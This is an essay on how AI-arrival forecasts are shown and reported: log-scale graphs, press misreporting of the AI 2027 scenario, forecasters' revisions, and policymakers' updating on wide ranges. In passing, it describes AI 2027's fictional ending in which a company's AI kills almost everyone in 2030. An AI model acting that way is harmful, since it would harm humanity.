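The log group also did worse at predicting total deaths a week ahead. It predicted 71,250 on average, compared with 63,429 for the linear group, and the actual number was 54,256. One reader of the summary objected that the questions were all about change over a week or so, which a linear graph shows directly, and that the log graph had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000. Romano and colleagues agreed that different questions or a different log graph might have produced better results.

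Many trained scientists misread graphs with log scales. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of Ecological Society of America members that received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. The ecologists interpreted graphs in which both axes were linear or both were logarithmic. On the main overall measure, 93% were right with linear axes and 56% with log axes.

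The ecologists' difficulties with log scales depended on the question. *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017), an earlier conference summary by Menge and colleagues, reported that 98–99% of respondents could tell on either scale whether an animal population rose or fell with distance from the edge of its habitat. But when asked which of two populations changed more steeply, 86% were right on a linear scale and 32% on a log scale. Menge's *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, an informal account of the study, reported that the ecologists' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them. One of the referees who rejected an earlier version of the paper had misread its log axes, taking distances of 1 to 100 metres for powers of ten up to 10¹⁰⁰.

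### Whether log graphs change attitudes

It is less clear that a log axis changes what people want done. In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2021) showed 891 online workers graphs of COVID-19 cases in the United States and three other countries. People who saw log axes expected less growth, thought the disease was less dangerous, and saw less need for government restrictions and individual effort. The effect on expected growth was the largest (a regression coefficient of −0.31 on a seven-point scale), and the other three effects were a little over half that size.

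The main analysis treated each person's ratings of four countries as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. But the log group also reported weaker intentions to wear masks and keep their distance from others. Each person answered those questions only once, so the effect does not depend on that flaw.

Ryan and Evers had weaker evidence about predictions. In two smaller experiments, with 266 and 403 people, none of their planned tests of accuracy was statistically significant. An analysis they chose afterwards found larger errors with log axes. Log axes made overestimates more common in one experiment and less common in the other, so they seem to scatter people's predictions more than bias them in one direction.

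*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 2,500 Canadians saw either a linear graph of cases in Canada, a log graph or no graph in early April 2020. The three groups gave essentially the same answers about whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected people to return to work. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or seen both kinds of graph. Support for the instruction also had little room to rise, because 54% of respondents gave it the maximum score of 10.

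In a simple comparison, the two groups in the American deaths experiment did not detectably differ in their support for closing businesses, how long they wanted them kept closed, their willingness to wear masks or their support for a tax to pay for masks. Romano and colleagues nevertheless reported that the scale affected policy preferences. The linear group was slightly more worried about the health crisis, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

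The policy effects appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other variables, including how well people understood the graph. The graph itself affected that understanding, so random assignment no longer protects the adjusted comparison from bias. The policy results are closer to the Canadian ones than the paper's title implies.

Graphs might sway readers more on an AI forecast than they did on COVID-19, because fewer readers have firm views about the date. However, none of these experiments asked people to read a range of dates on a log time axis. The pandemic graphs put cases or deaths on the log axis and time on a linear one, and Menge's graphs showed populations against distance.

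The ecologists' results suggest that readers of such an axis would know which of two dates comes first but would misjudge how many years separate them. They might think the wait from 3 to 10 years is as long as the wait from 30 to 100. For a bar, that mistake barely affects their sense of how likely an early arrival is, provided they can read the dates. The labels inside the bar therefore probably matter more than the scale. A reader who sees only "3" and "100" at the two ends and misses the log spacing will put the middle at about 50 years, but if "17 years" is printed at the midpoint, the same reader can get the date right without understanding logarithms.

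In *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, Melnik-Leroy tested people from the humanities and the formal sciences and found that both linear and log scales can strongly distort interpretation when used in the wrong context. A linear axis is therefore not a neutral default for a forecast whose probability is bunched at one end.

### How long a century feels

One objection to log time axes is that they conflict with how people think about time. Perceptual Edge's *Logarithmic Confusion* argues that people divide time into equal units, such as days, weeks, years, decades and centuries, and that log scales suit only audiences trained to use them. Each unit does divide time equally, but the units themselves increase by multiples, since a decade is ten years and a century is ten decades. An axis with equal spaces between "1 year", "10 years" and "100 years" uses familiar units, even if few people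 have seen them arranged that way.

There is also evidence that the future feels compressed. In Zauberman, Kim and colleagues' *Discounting Time and Time Discounting* (2009), people's sense of how long a future period would last did not grow in proportion to its actual length. They had marked each duration on a line between "very short" and "very long", and the fixed ends of the line could have squeezed the longer durations together. To address this, Kim and Zauberman (2009), in *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting*, let 66 students draw a line of any length on a computer for each of twelve periods. They modelled the felt duration T of a period of length t as

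T = α × t^β

where α reflects how long the future feels overall, and a β below 1 means that each extra month adds less than the one before.

This model gives a rough estimate of which point would feel like the middle of a range from 3 to 100 years. If β were 0.5, a 100-year wait would feel about 6 times as long as a 3-year wait, instead of 33 times. The point that felt halfway would be about 34 years away, between the log midpoint of 17, which is the forecaster's median, and the linear midpoint of 51.5. Readers with this sense of time would still place the middle of the range at about twice the forecaster's median, but a log axis would distort their picture of the future less than a comparison in calendar years suggests.

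The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and applying the model to AI forecasts is a very large extrapolation. The students judged periods of 3 to 36 months, so their longest period was the same as the shortest in "3 to 100 years". People can also feel that two distant dates are close together without thinking them equally likely.

Readers may also respond differently to a forecast that gives a date than to one that gives a delay. Daniel Read and colleagues reported in 2005 that people choosing between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later were more patient when they saw the payment dates than when they saw the equivalent delays, possibly because a delay draws attention to the wait. If the same is true of forecasts, "by 2126" would seem less remote than "within 100 years", and readers would find the late end of the range less reassuring. But those choices involved money and much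 shorter waits, so the finding is little more than a reason to test both wordings.

### Years, dates and presidential terms

Ord gave his forecast in March 2026, so "3 to 100 years" is the same interval as "2029 to 2126". The width is obvious in the first version because 100 is many times larger than 3. With dates, readers must subtract the current year to see how much further away the later one is, because 2126 is only 5% larger than 2029 as a number. However, dates stay correct when someone repeats the forecast a year later, and readers can compare them with other plans, such as when a child will leave school or a mortgage will end.

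Converting a delay into a date can also add precision that the forecaster never intended. "2126" sounds more like the result of a calculation than a round number like "100 years" does. Writing for Forethought, Ord warns of a similar problem with single numbers, since he expects almost everyone to hear "4 years" as roughly "between 3 and 5 years". A range such as "2029 to some time after 2100" would better reflect how little the forecaster knows about the late end.

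Presidential terms suit officials who plan around elections. Ord's imaginary policymaker uses them for Kokotajlo's range of about 1 to 25 years, concluding that AI could arrive next year or six terms from now. The equivalent for "3 to 100 years" would be "within one to 25 presidential terms", which is correct only if the count starts in the right place. Three years is less than a full term, so "within one term" sounds like the current president's term, but the three years end in March 2029, two months after the next president takes office. "Between the next presidential term and the 25th after this one" would be clearer, although nobody plans as far ahead as the 25th.

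Terms are more useful for dividing up the probability than for stating the ends of the range. Starting from March 2026, the illustrative forecast gives a 9% chance of arrival in the rest of the current term, 16% in the next, 12% in the one after that, 9% in the fourth and about 54% later. An official can see from this how much of the risk might fall within a given term. Grouping by term also moves the peak again. The most likely year is 2028, in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, partly because more than a year of the current term had already passed by March 2026.

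None of the three wordings shows where the probability lies within the range. In an online discussion of Forethought's piece, a reader told Ord that most people found "between 2030 and 2040" pathetically vague, although that is far narrower than Ord's own range. Ord suggested saying instead that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This tells readers what each date means, which a bare interval does not. But it leaves out the long tail of later dates, and "probably" is somewhat strong for Ord's own forecast, whose median is 2038.

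### Who can use a log axis, and with what labels

A log axis is most useful to analysts who need to see the next few years and the next century on one graph, or to compare forecasts whose medians are decades apart. An official who only needs to know the risk before the next election would learn more from a single percentage, as would most newspaper readers. The ecologists' results are a reason not to assume that experts, or people who say they are used to log scales, will read them correctly.

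The labels should be actual times, not logarithms. Calling Bullshit's *Logarithmic scales* points out that if the axis shows only exponents, a reader who overlooks the word "log" in the graph's title will get the scale completely wrong. Among the ecologists, 84% preferred plain values on a log scale. For the illustrative forecast, the main labels could be 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years, which are almost evenly spaced, with the calendar years 2027, 2029, 2036, 2056 and 2126 underneath. The graph should mark the median at 17 years and explain that there is a 50% chance of arrival before then. It should also state that there is a 10% chance of arrival before the bar starts and a 10% chance after it ends. A note could add that each labeled time is roughly three times as far from today as the one before it.

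Such a note will help some readers but not all. In a study by Ryan and Evers, a video of less than two minutes about linear and log graphs reduced, but did not remove, the difference between the two graphs in how people judged the growth and danger of COVID-19. Ryan and Evers recommend printing a linear graph beside any log graph meant for the public. Romano and colleagues considered testing that combination but decided to keep their two groups larger, and they had expected that people who saw both graphs would simply rely on the linear one. For an AI forecast, those people would be relying on the linear bar, which gives more than half its length to the years after 50.

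## How news reports turn a range into a date

Most people see a headline rather than the forecaster's curve or bar. A headline has room for about one number, so someone has to pick a single statistic from the distribution. Writers may also leave out the probability attached to it, the definition of the event, or the forecaster's name. Any one of these omissions might do little harm, but reports on *AI 2027* made all of them. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have kept a dated record of their forecasts, so readers can check how far the published dates strayed from them.

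### How 2027 became the forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company whose AI comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027. Within about a year the AI is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, the company races against China and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people survive. The introduction calls the scenario a "best guess" and "one of many possible futures", but a reader can't tell from either phrase how likely the authors thought it was.

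AI 2027 took the first step from a range to a date by putting the mode, the single most likely year, in its title. When it was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The launch post on Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but people repeat a subtitle less often than a title.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Lifland said the authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. Both endings have the same intelligence explosion in 2027 and differ over whether humanity survives, so including both could make the authors seem less certain of doom but not of the year.

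Early coverage kept some of the doubt. Introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the New York Times programme *Interesting Times*, Ross Douthat told listeners that "by 2027" some kind of machine god "may be with us". The "may" is fair, but "by 2027" sounds like a deadline, and Kokotajlo thought it would more likely than not take longer. The Week's headline, *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, asserted nothing because it was a question, but it linked the apocalypse to 2027, and nobody dies in the scenario until 2030.

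In November 2025, the authors added a note to the scenario's introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". A reporter who read the note a few weeks later would have known not to compare 2027 with a new median, but would have had to look elsewhere for the earlier medians, which the note did not include.

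### The reports of January 2026

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published its new forecasting model, with a website where visitors could enter their own assumptions. By default, the site showed dates calculated from Lifland's assumptions. Several news organisations treated the new dates as a retreat from the old one. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror promised to tell readers "exactly how long is left", although the expert's 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The trade publication eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking the date of humanity's end.

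Later in January, the AI Futures Project published a correction that sorted the errors into three kinds and named the outlets responsible for each.

| Outlet | Implied the authors had been confident of 2027 | Compared the old mode with a different statistic | Presented dates from Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
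| Independent | | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Post | | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | | |

The charge in the middle column is the most technical of the three, and it explains most of the apparent change of mind. The old number was the mode, the year the authors considered most likely. In four of the outlets, the new number came from running the model once with every assumption at its median. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. In a right-skewed forecast the median comes later than the mode, so either comparison would have shown a delay even if nobody had changed their mind.

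Sheridan (2026) opens the Inc article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* by stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. Kokotajlo made no such prediction. He and his co-authors placed the deaths in 2030, and only in one of the scenario's two endings. Sheridan then reports that Kokotajlo "now" forecasts superintelligence in 2034. The correction does not list Inc under the third kind of error, but this looks like the same mistake, since 2034 is the date other reports took from the model.

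By contrast, The Independent's longer report, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, is more careful than the correction suggests. It correctly describes 2027 as "the most likely year" for AI to automate coding. It quotes Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", and includes the newer estimate of "around 2030" and an acknowledgement of the uncertainty. It attributes the 2034 date to the group's modelling and never directly to Kokotajlo. But he is the only forecaster it names, so the charge that it confuses the two forecasters depends on readers inferring that the date is his.

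Readers learn that the process has slipped by about three years, but also that superintelligence, which the scenario placed in late 2027, is now due in 2034, a delay of more than six years. The three years probably refer to automated coding. The article doesn't explain that "around 2030", "the 2030s" and "2034" are dates for different events, or that they come from different people's assumptions. The headline also attributes a warning "in 'doom timeline'" to an expert. He is Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who had no part in the project and told the newspaper that he disagreed with its timeline. His warning was conditional on nobody working out how to make AI safe, and he called the timing "an open question".

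Even the correct parts of that article were easily lost in summary. The Independent published a bullet-point version in which the project "initially predicted" that AI could develop superintelligence by 2027, with no mention that 2027 was only the most likely year. A reader who saw only this version would reasonably conclude that the forecasters had named a date and then retracted it.

The outlets' side of the dispute is mostly unknown. The AI Futures Project wrote to the general contact address of each publication, and only one replied, to deny any mistake in its article. A reader of the correction suggested writing directly to the reporters and their editors, which would probably have been more effective. But the forecasters conceded that the comparison was "tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently", and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's dates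 first. Lifland's name had always been beside the graphs, but a reporter in a hurry could easily assume that the numbers came from Kokotajlo, the group's most famous member.

### How long the delay was

The size of the delay depends on which two numbers one subtracts. In the table, a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as it does in the forecasters' records.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
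|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode for AGI, old and new | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, old and new | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI, old and new | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode and new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
| The scenario's superintelligence and the date in the press | 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |

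The first three rows compare equivalent figures. Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year, shown in the first row, was "not that different". The last row, which is the comparison in the Inc article, makes the change look nearly three times as large as the movement in Kokotajlo's median. Reporting only the first row and saying that the forecasters had hardly moved would also be misleading, because between April 2025 and January 2026 they had come to think that a long wait was more likely, and the mode is the statistic least affected by that change.

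A report could have avoided this problem by giving a probability for a fixed date. Around the time of these articles, Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%, according to Lifland. "One in five by the end of next year, down from a higher figure last spring" is no longer than many headlines, and readers can understand it without knowing what a mode is.

### The forecasters' record

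The word "delays" in a headline also suggests that the forecasters had only ever pushed their estimates later. Their published record shows that they also moved them earlier, and by much more. The figures below are medians for AGI, which in recent years has meant AI that at least matches top experts.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
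| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The first few entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is the group's guess at his median in 2018, when he gave a 30% chance by 2040 and the event was defined more loosely. But the trend is too big to be an artefact. His median moved about four decades earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022, while the delay that made the news in January 2026 was two and a half years.

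The forecast also changed. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland both brought their dates for AGI forward by about a year and a half, because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they had expected. (The April row of the table applies that shift to the January figures.) For an automated coder, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An August update brought the dates forward slightly more.

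Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest change of the year to their forecasts on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They did so mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic much more than the team had thought possible so soon. Kokotajlo, the team member who expected AI soonest, had previously given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. After the update, every member of the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave AI that outperforms top experts, the milestone in the table, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

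Old versions of the story kept circulating after these changes. As late as 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved a median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. That sentence mistakes a mode for a median and one forecaster's assumptions for another's. Further down, the article gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, as the January reports had, so somebody had swapped one milestone for another in the headline. The report was also nine months out of date. Writers who work from an earlier article instead of the forecasters' own page can't correct its errors and may add their own.

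### When the event loses its definition

AGI and superintelligence are different milestones, but both sound like "very powerful AI" to most readers, so a writer can swap them without noticing. The same confusion can arise within a single study. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, as the first section explained, the 50% date was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. A headline could accurately report either year, so two newspapers could appear to be covering different surveys.

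New Scientist's headline in January 2024 gave the 5% chance of human extinction, which was the median answer to another question in the survey, and the article left both dates to the text. One headline isn't enough to establish which figure the press generally preferred, but the choice is understandable. Extinction needs no definition, whereas an editor who put 2047 in the headline would have had to explain what machines would be doing by then and why a second date was 69 years later.

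Some writers insist on definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), examined the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report ends with nine predictions for the following twelve months, the last of which is just "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions publicly a year later, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee objects that nobody can grade this one because it has no definition, and compares it with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast, whose definition specifies the range of work, the quality and the cost.

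Yet even Lee omits the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 when giving the panel's median as 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's own heading had done. Conditions seem especially likely to be dropped, perhaps because a sentence still reads well without them.

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters have estimated when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and their November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who thinks governments or companies may intervene would therefore expect the milestones to come later than these dates. The group is itself campaigning for such an intervention. In July its essay *AI 2040* proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The year in that title is a target, but the year in the title of an earlier work by the group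 was a most likely date, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the two for an old forecast and a new one.

### Reports of changing dates in late 2026

The November update also shows that forecasters can reduce their own ranges to a single year. Its full title continues *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, in which only "Looks Like" signals uncertainty. The body gives one milestone a 35–65% chance, describes the other as "likely", and compares several methods whose central dates for the AI researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028.

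A reply by the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, compressed the forecast further. It correctly reports the 35–65% chance of AI that matches or exceeds top experts, but the next sentence says that "in short, they predict superintelligence in 2027". Under the AI Futures Project's definitions, superintelligence must be much better than the best experts, not just match or exceed them. A 35–65% chance also means the event is about as likely to happen as not. Tadepalli's argument, that faster AI research need not quickly lead to AI superhuman at everything else, does not depend on this summary, and readers can find the original forecast in the preceding sentence. But someone who sees only the title will think that one side expects superintelligence in 2027 and the other doesn't, though the two sides might differ by as little as 20 percentage points.

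*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered the same update but kept more of the distribution. Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. The post says that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this, and equally bad if it fails when AI takes longer. It also lists six things people may mean by "timelines", from the development of a system with particular abilities to the death of every human being. These details take several paragraphs, while a section heading, which has less room, states only that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel "Now Expects Superintelligence by 2030".

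Company leaders tend to offer a single date, often without making clear whether it is a median, a goal or the earliest plausible moment. Anthropic's date for powerful AI was early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher had to write a definition before judging the forecast, and then gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. The researcher gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all but wished it had been more precise. OpenAI labelled its date more clearly. Sam Altman described "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" as an internal goal and added that the company "may totally fail" to meet it. The Inc article that badly misreported *AI 2027* quoted both the goal and the caveat accurately, possibly because Altman had put them in plain words close together.

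When company leaders gave these dates, they did not say how much later AGI might arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. "Within five years" includes no probability and leaves out every later date, so a reporter could not have worked out an uncertainty range from it. Independent forecasters give probabilities far more often, so when news reports omit their ranges, writing and editing choices are more clearly the cause.

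### What climate coverage suggests

These examples can't show how common such errors are. The January correction includes only outlets that made mistakes, and nobody had a reason to write about reports that handled the forecast well. Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of how often news reports of AI arrival dates include a range, a probability or a definition.

For the book *Climate Change in the Media* (2013), James Painter examined about 350 articles about climate change from newspapers in six countries. Roughly four in five mentioned some kind of uncertainty, and about as many described disaster. Only about a quarter discussed risk explicitly, for instance by giving odds or probabilities. So the newspapers generally reported that there was uncertainty, but usually without the numbers a reader would need to judge how much.

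The better reports on AI dates follow the same pattern. The Independent told its readers that "a lot of uncertainty" remained, but not that Kokotajlo's 80% interval stretched past 2050. In the trust experiments, vague admissions of doubt did more harm than numerical ranges, so this compromise is unfortunate if those results carry over. The comparison with climate is loose, however. The articles Painter studied covered reports from an international panel that had agreed on its wording for stating likelihoods. AI forecasters have no such panel, so a journalist reporting their uncertainty has to learn each group's milestones and statistics separately.

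### The case for naming a year

The best argument for putting a year in the title is that people read the result. Hardly any policymaker will read a paper whose title gives an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. According to Axios, US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and Sheridan reports that Vance later urged Pope Leo XIV to provide international leadership on the dangers it described. Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thinks a concrete story feels more real than an abstract argument. In his view, some people fixed on 2027 itself, but many others moved in the right direction by realising that AGI could arrive soon.

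Lifland also described a trade-off much like the one between informativeness and accuracy. A vague scenario is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives other people something specific to dispute. He was disappointed that few people did so in any depth, although the team had offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Much of the discussion was about the date, more than the team had expected, and Lifland thought this was partly because of the title.

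In an online discussion of Forethought's piece, one reader objected that naming the most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous" when the authors' medians were 2028 and 2031. Lifland replied that naming the most likely year is fair if it lies roughly between the forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster is open about it. *AI 2027* narrowly meets the first condition, since Alexander estimated a probability of about 20% that events would move as fast as the scenario or faster. It meets the second less well, since the group later admitted that the old medians had been hard to find.

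Another commenter defended the choice of 2027 by comparing it to project planning. Someone who adds up every step may get four months and still tell a manager to expect six, because something usually goes wrong. The four-month plan is easier to follow and criticise, since no one can say in advance which step will cause the delay. On this view, 2027 was the schedule without unexpected setbacks. This is a good reason to write the story that way, but newspaper readers couldn't question a title as a manager can question a plan, and they had no way of knowing that the allowance for delays was missing.

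In the same discussion, the objector thought that a date between 2028 and 2030 would have been more prudent because it would have kept the scenario relevant for longer and exposed its authors to less ridicule if 2027 passed uneventfully. The reply was that it can be just as prudent to warn people about a serious danger that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. Both arguments are reasonable, but choosing a later date to protect the forecaster's future standing conflicts with protecting the public now.

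The year's contribution to the scenario's success is also uncertain. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, which Lifland considers a very large contribution, and Kokotajlo was already known for an earlier set of predictions that had held up well. The same story called "AI 2030" might have done nearly as well. Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests that an early year does little to persuade people who are already reading. It may still lead more people to open and share a text, but they did not test this.

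A forecaster who decides that the attention is worth the risk of misreporting can at least reduce that risk. The January errors were possible because the title and the website showed different statistics, and nobody had yet collected the medians in one place. If the scenario's first page and the model's website had both given Kokotajlo's median and his probability of AGI by the end of 2027, reporters could have calculated the change in his forecast from matching figures.

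## How policymakers use wide ranges

Officials can ask a forecaster for the whole distribution instead of relying on headlines, and they may have to make decisions based on it. If transformative AI could arrive in 3 years or in 100, an official can delay until more is known, hedge by preparing for both early and late dates, or carry on as before. Researchers do not seem to have run an experiment that records which of these officials choose when given a very wide forecast of a date. They have, however, shown climate negotiators, aid officials and military officers narrower ranges and other kinds of uncertainty.

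### Climate negotiators in Paris

For *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) interviewed 217 people at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations. The researchers call the others policymakers too, though the questionnaire's options for "role" included journalist and private-sector representative.

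Interviewers first asked how much warmer the world would be in 2100 than before industrialisation if countries kept their pledges. Participants gave a probability for each of four ranges: less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and more than 4°C. They considered 2–3°C the most likely, closely followed by 3–4°C. The median probability for less than 2°C was only 8%, although the conference ended with an agreement to keep warming "well below 2°C". Only 18% of participants gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the other participants' answers.

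The interviewers then described one possible path for global emissions and showed what 30 climate models projected for it. Everyone saw a box covering the middle 90% of the models' estimates, with a line at the mean. One group saw only this, a second also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and a third also saw a dot for every model. Participants then gave the four probabilities again, assuming that emissions followed that path.

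About 19% of participants adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it and 18% did not change any of their answers. Most of those who moved towards it did not move far. Bosetti and colleagues measured the distance between participants' answers and the forecast on a scale where zero means the two sets of probabilities are identical. The average distance fell only from 0.41 to 0.32.

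Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone without special knowledge of climate models should have adopted the forecast. That standard is a little strict, because thirty models can share the same mistakes, and an official could reasonably put more probability outside their range. The researchers also acknowledge that some participants may have kept allowing for doubts about future emissions, despite the instruction to take the emissions path as given.

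Seeing a dot for every model made participants more likely to move towards the forecast in every temperature range except the highest. But the improvement was not statistically significant on some other measures, including overall distance. Participants found the three formats equally credible.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 MBA students who were preparing to play national delegates in a simulated negotiation. The students started with similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecast, and 25% adopted it almost exactly. The format made no detectable difference to the students, so the best graph for students may not be the best one for officials.

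The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students, which may have made them less willing to change. Among the policymakers, negotiators ended up further from the forecast than the others. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may hesitate to give answers that conflict with their country's position, whereas the students did not represent a government. The students were also younger, with an average age of 25 compared with 42 for the policymakers.

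AI forecasters should probably expect at least as much resistance. The Paris participants saw projections from an established international body about a subject they worked on, and most still gave more weight to their earlier views. AI forecasters have no comparable set of models, and their ranges are much wider.

### How much officials notice the width

A wide interval should change people's minds less than a narrow one. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether it does among 400 people at workshops and offices of two development banks. About a fifth were government policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment, saw the results of two invented studies, and then assigned probabilities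 again. Vivalt and Coville varied the width of the studies' confidence intervals.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining old beliefs with new evidence,

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

k = (spread of old belief)² / [(spread of old belief)² + (spread of study)²]

Suppose an official's own 95% interval extends 2 percentage points on either side of a best guess. If a study's interval is equally wide, k is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, so the official should move halfway to the study's result. If the study's interval extends 5 points on either side, k is 4/(4 + 25), or about 0.14, so the official should move only about 14% of the way.

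Participants seemed to adjust less for width than this rule requires, a bias Vivalt and Coville call "variance neglect", but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three tests. In a simulation based on their estimates, someone who had seen six studies would end up with an interval 31% narrower than the evidence justified. Vivalt and Coville found no clear difference in this bias between policymakers, aid staff and researchers. But policymakers had been more certain than researchers from the start, despite knowing less about the programmes.

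A follow-up experiment with online workers suggests that people also misunderstand coverage. Participants would pay an average of 24.0 tokens for a study with a 99% interval 6.9 points wide and 22.4 for one with a 95% interval 5.3 points wide, even though the two intervals describe the same precision. The higher percentage may have impressed them, as "90%" may have impressed people in the flood experiment.

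If these results carry over to dates, an official who hears "a median of 17 years, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100" may treat the 17 almost as seriously as if the interval were much narrower. The official could misuse the forecast just by remembering the median and forgetting the range, even without finding the range evasive, reassuring or alarming.

Officials also tend to be too certain in their own judgements. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability estimates by 1,894 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement less certain. Their biases were similar for questions about the present and the future. Officials, like other readers, may therefore rarely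 see a range that is wide enough. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence, but Friedman did not test whether it helped officials interpret other people's forecasts.

### Numbers and caution

Intelligence agencies often express probability in words such as "likely", partly because they fear that numbers would make guesswork look scientific and encourage rash decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear with 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers. The officials read about proposals such as a raid to rescue hostages. In one version, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others that there was a 65% chance.

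Numbers did not make the officials more eager to act. In the main group of 208, average support across all the scenarios was about the same with numbers as with words, but for the 65% version of the raid, numbers reduced support by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. This was one of several comparisons, so the difference could have been due to chance, but a second group of 199 officials, who saw only this version, gave a similar result. In that group, numbers reduced support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11.

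This experiment is evidence for giving officials probabilities, but it also suggests that numbers can encourage delay. Waiting may be wise when the alternative is to send soldiers into a building where there may be no hostages. It's less clear which choice is cautious for AI, since an official may see new regulation as a risk or as protection against one. The officials saw only single probabilities, so the experiment does not show how they would react to a range.

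In a second experiment, officials estimated probabilities themselves. Using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. An official who wants to know the chance of AGI within five years may therefore get a more useful number from a forecaster than from colleagues.

### Why governments ask for one number

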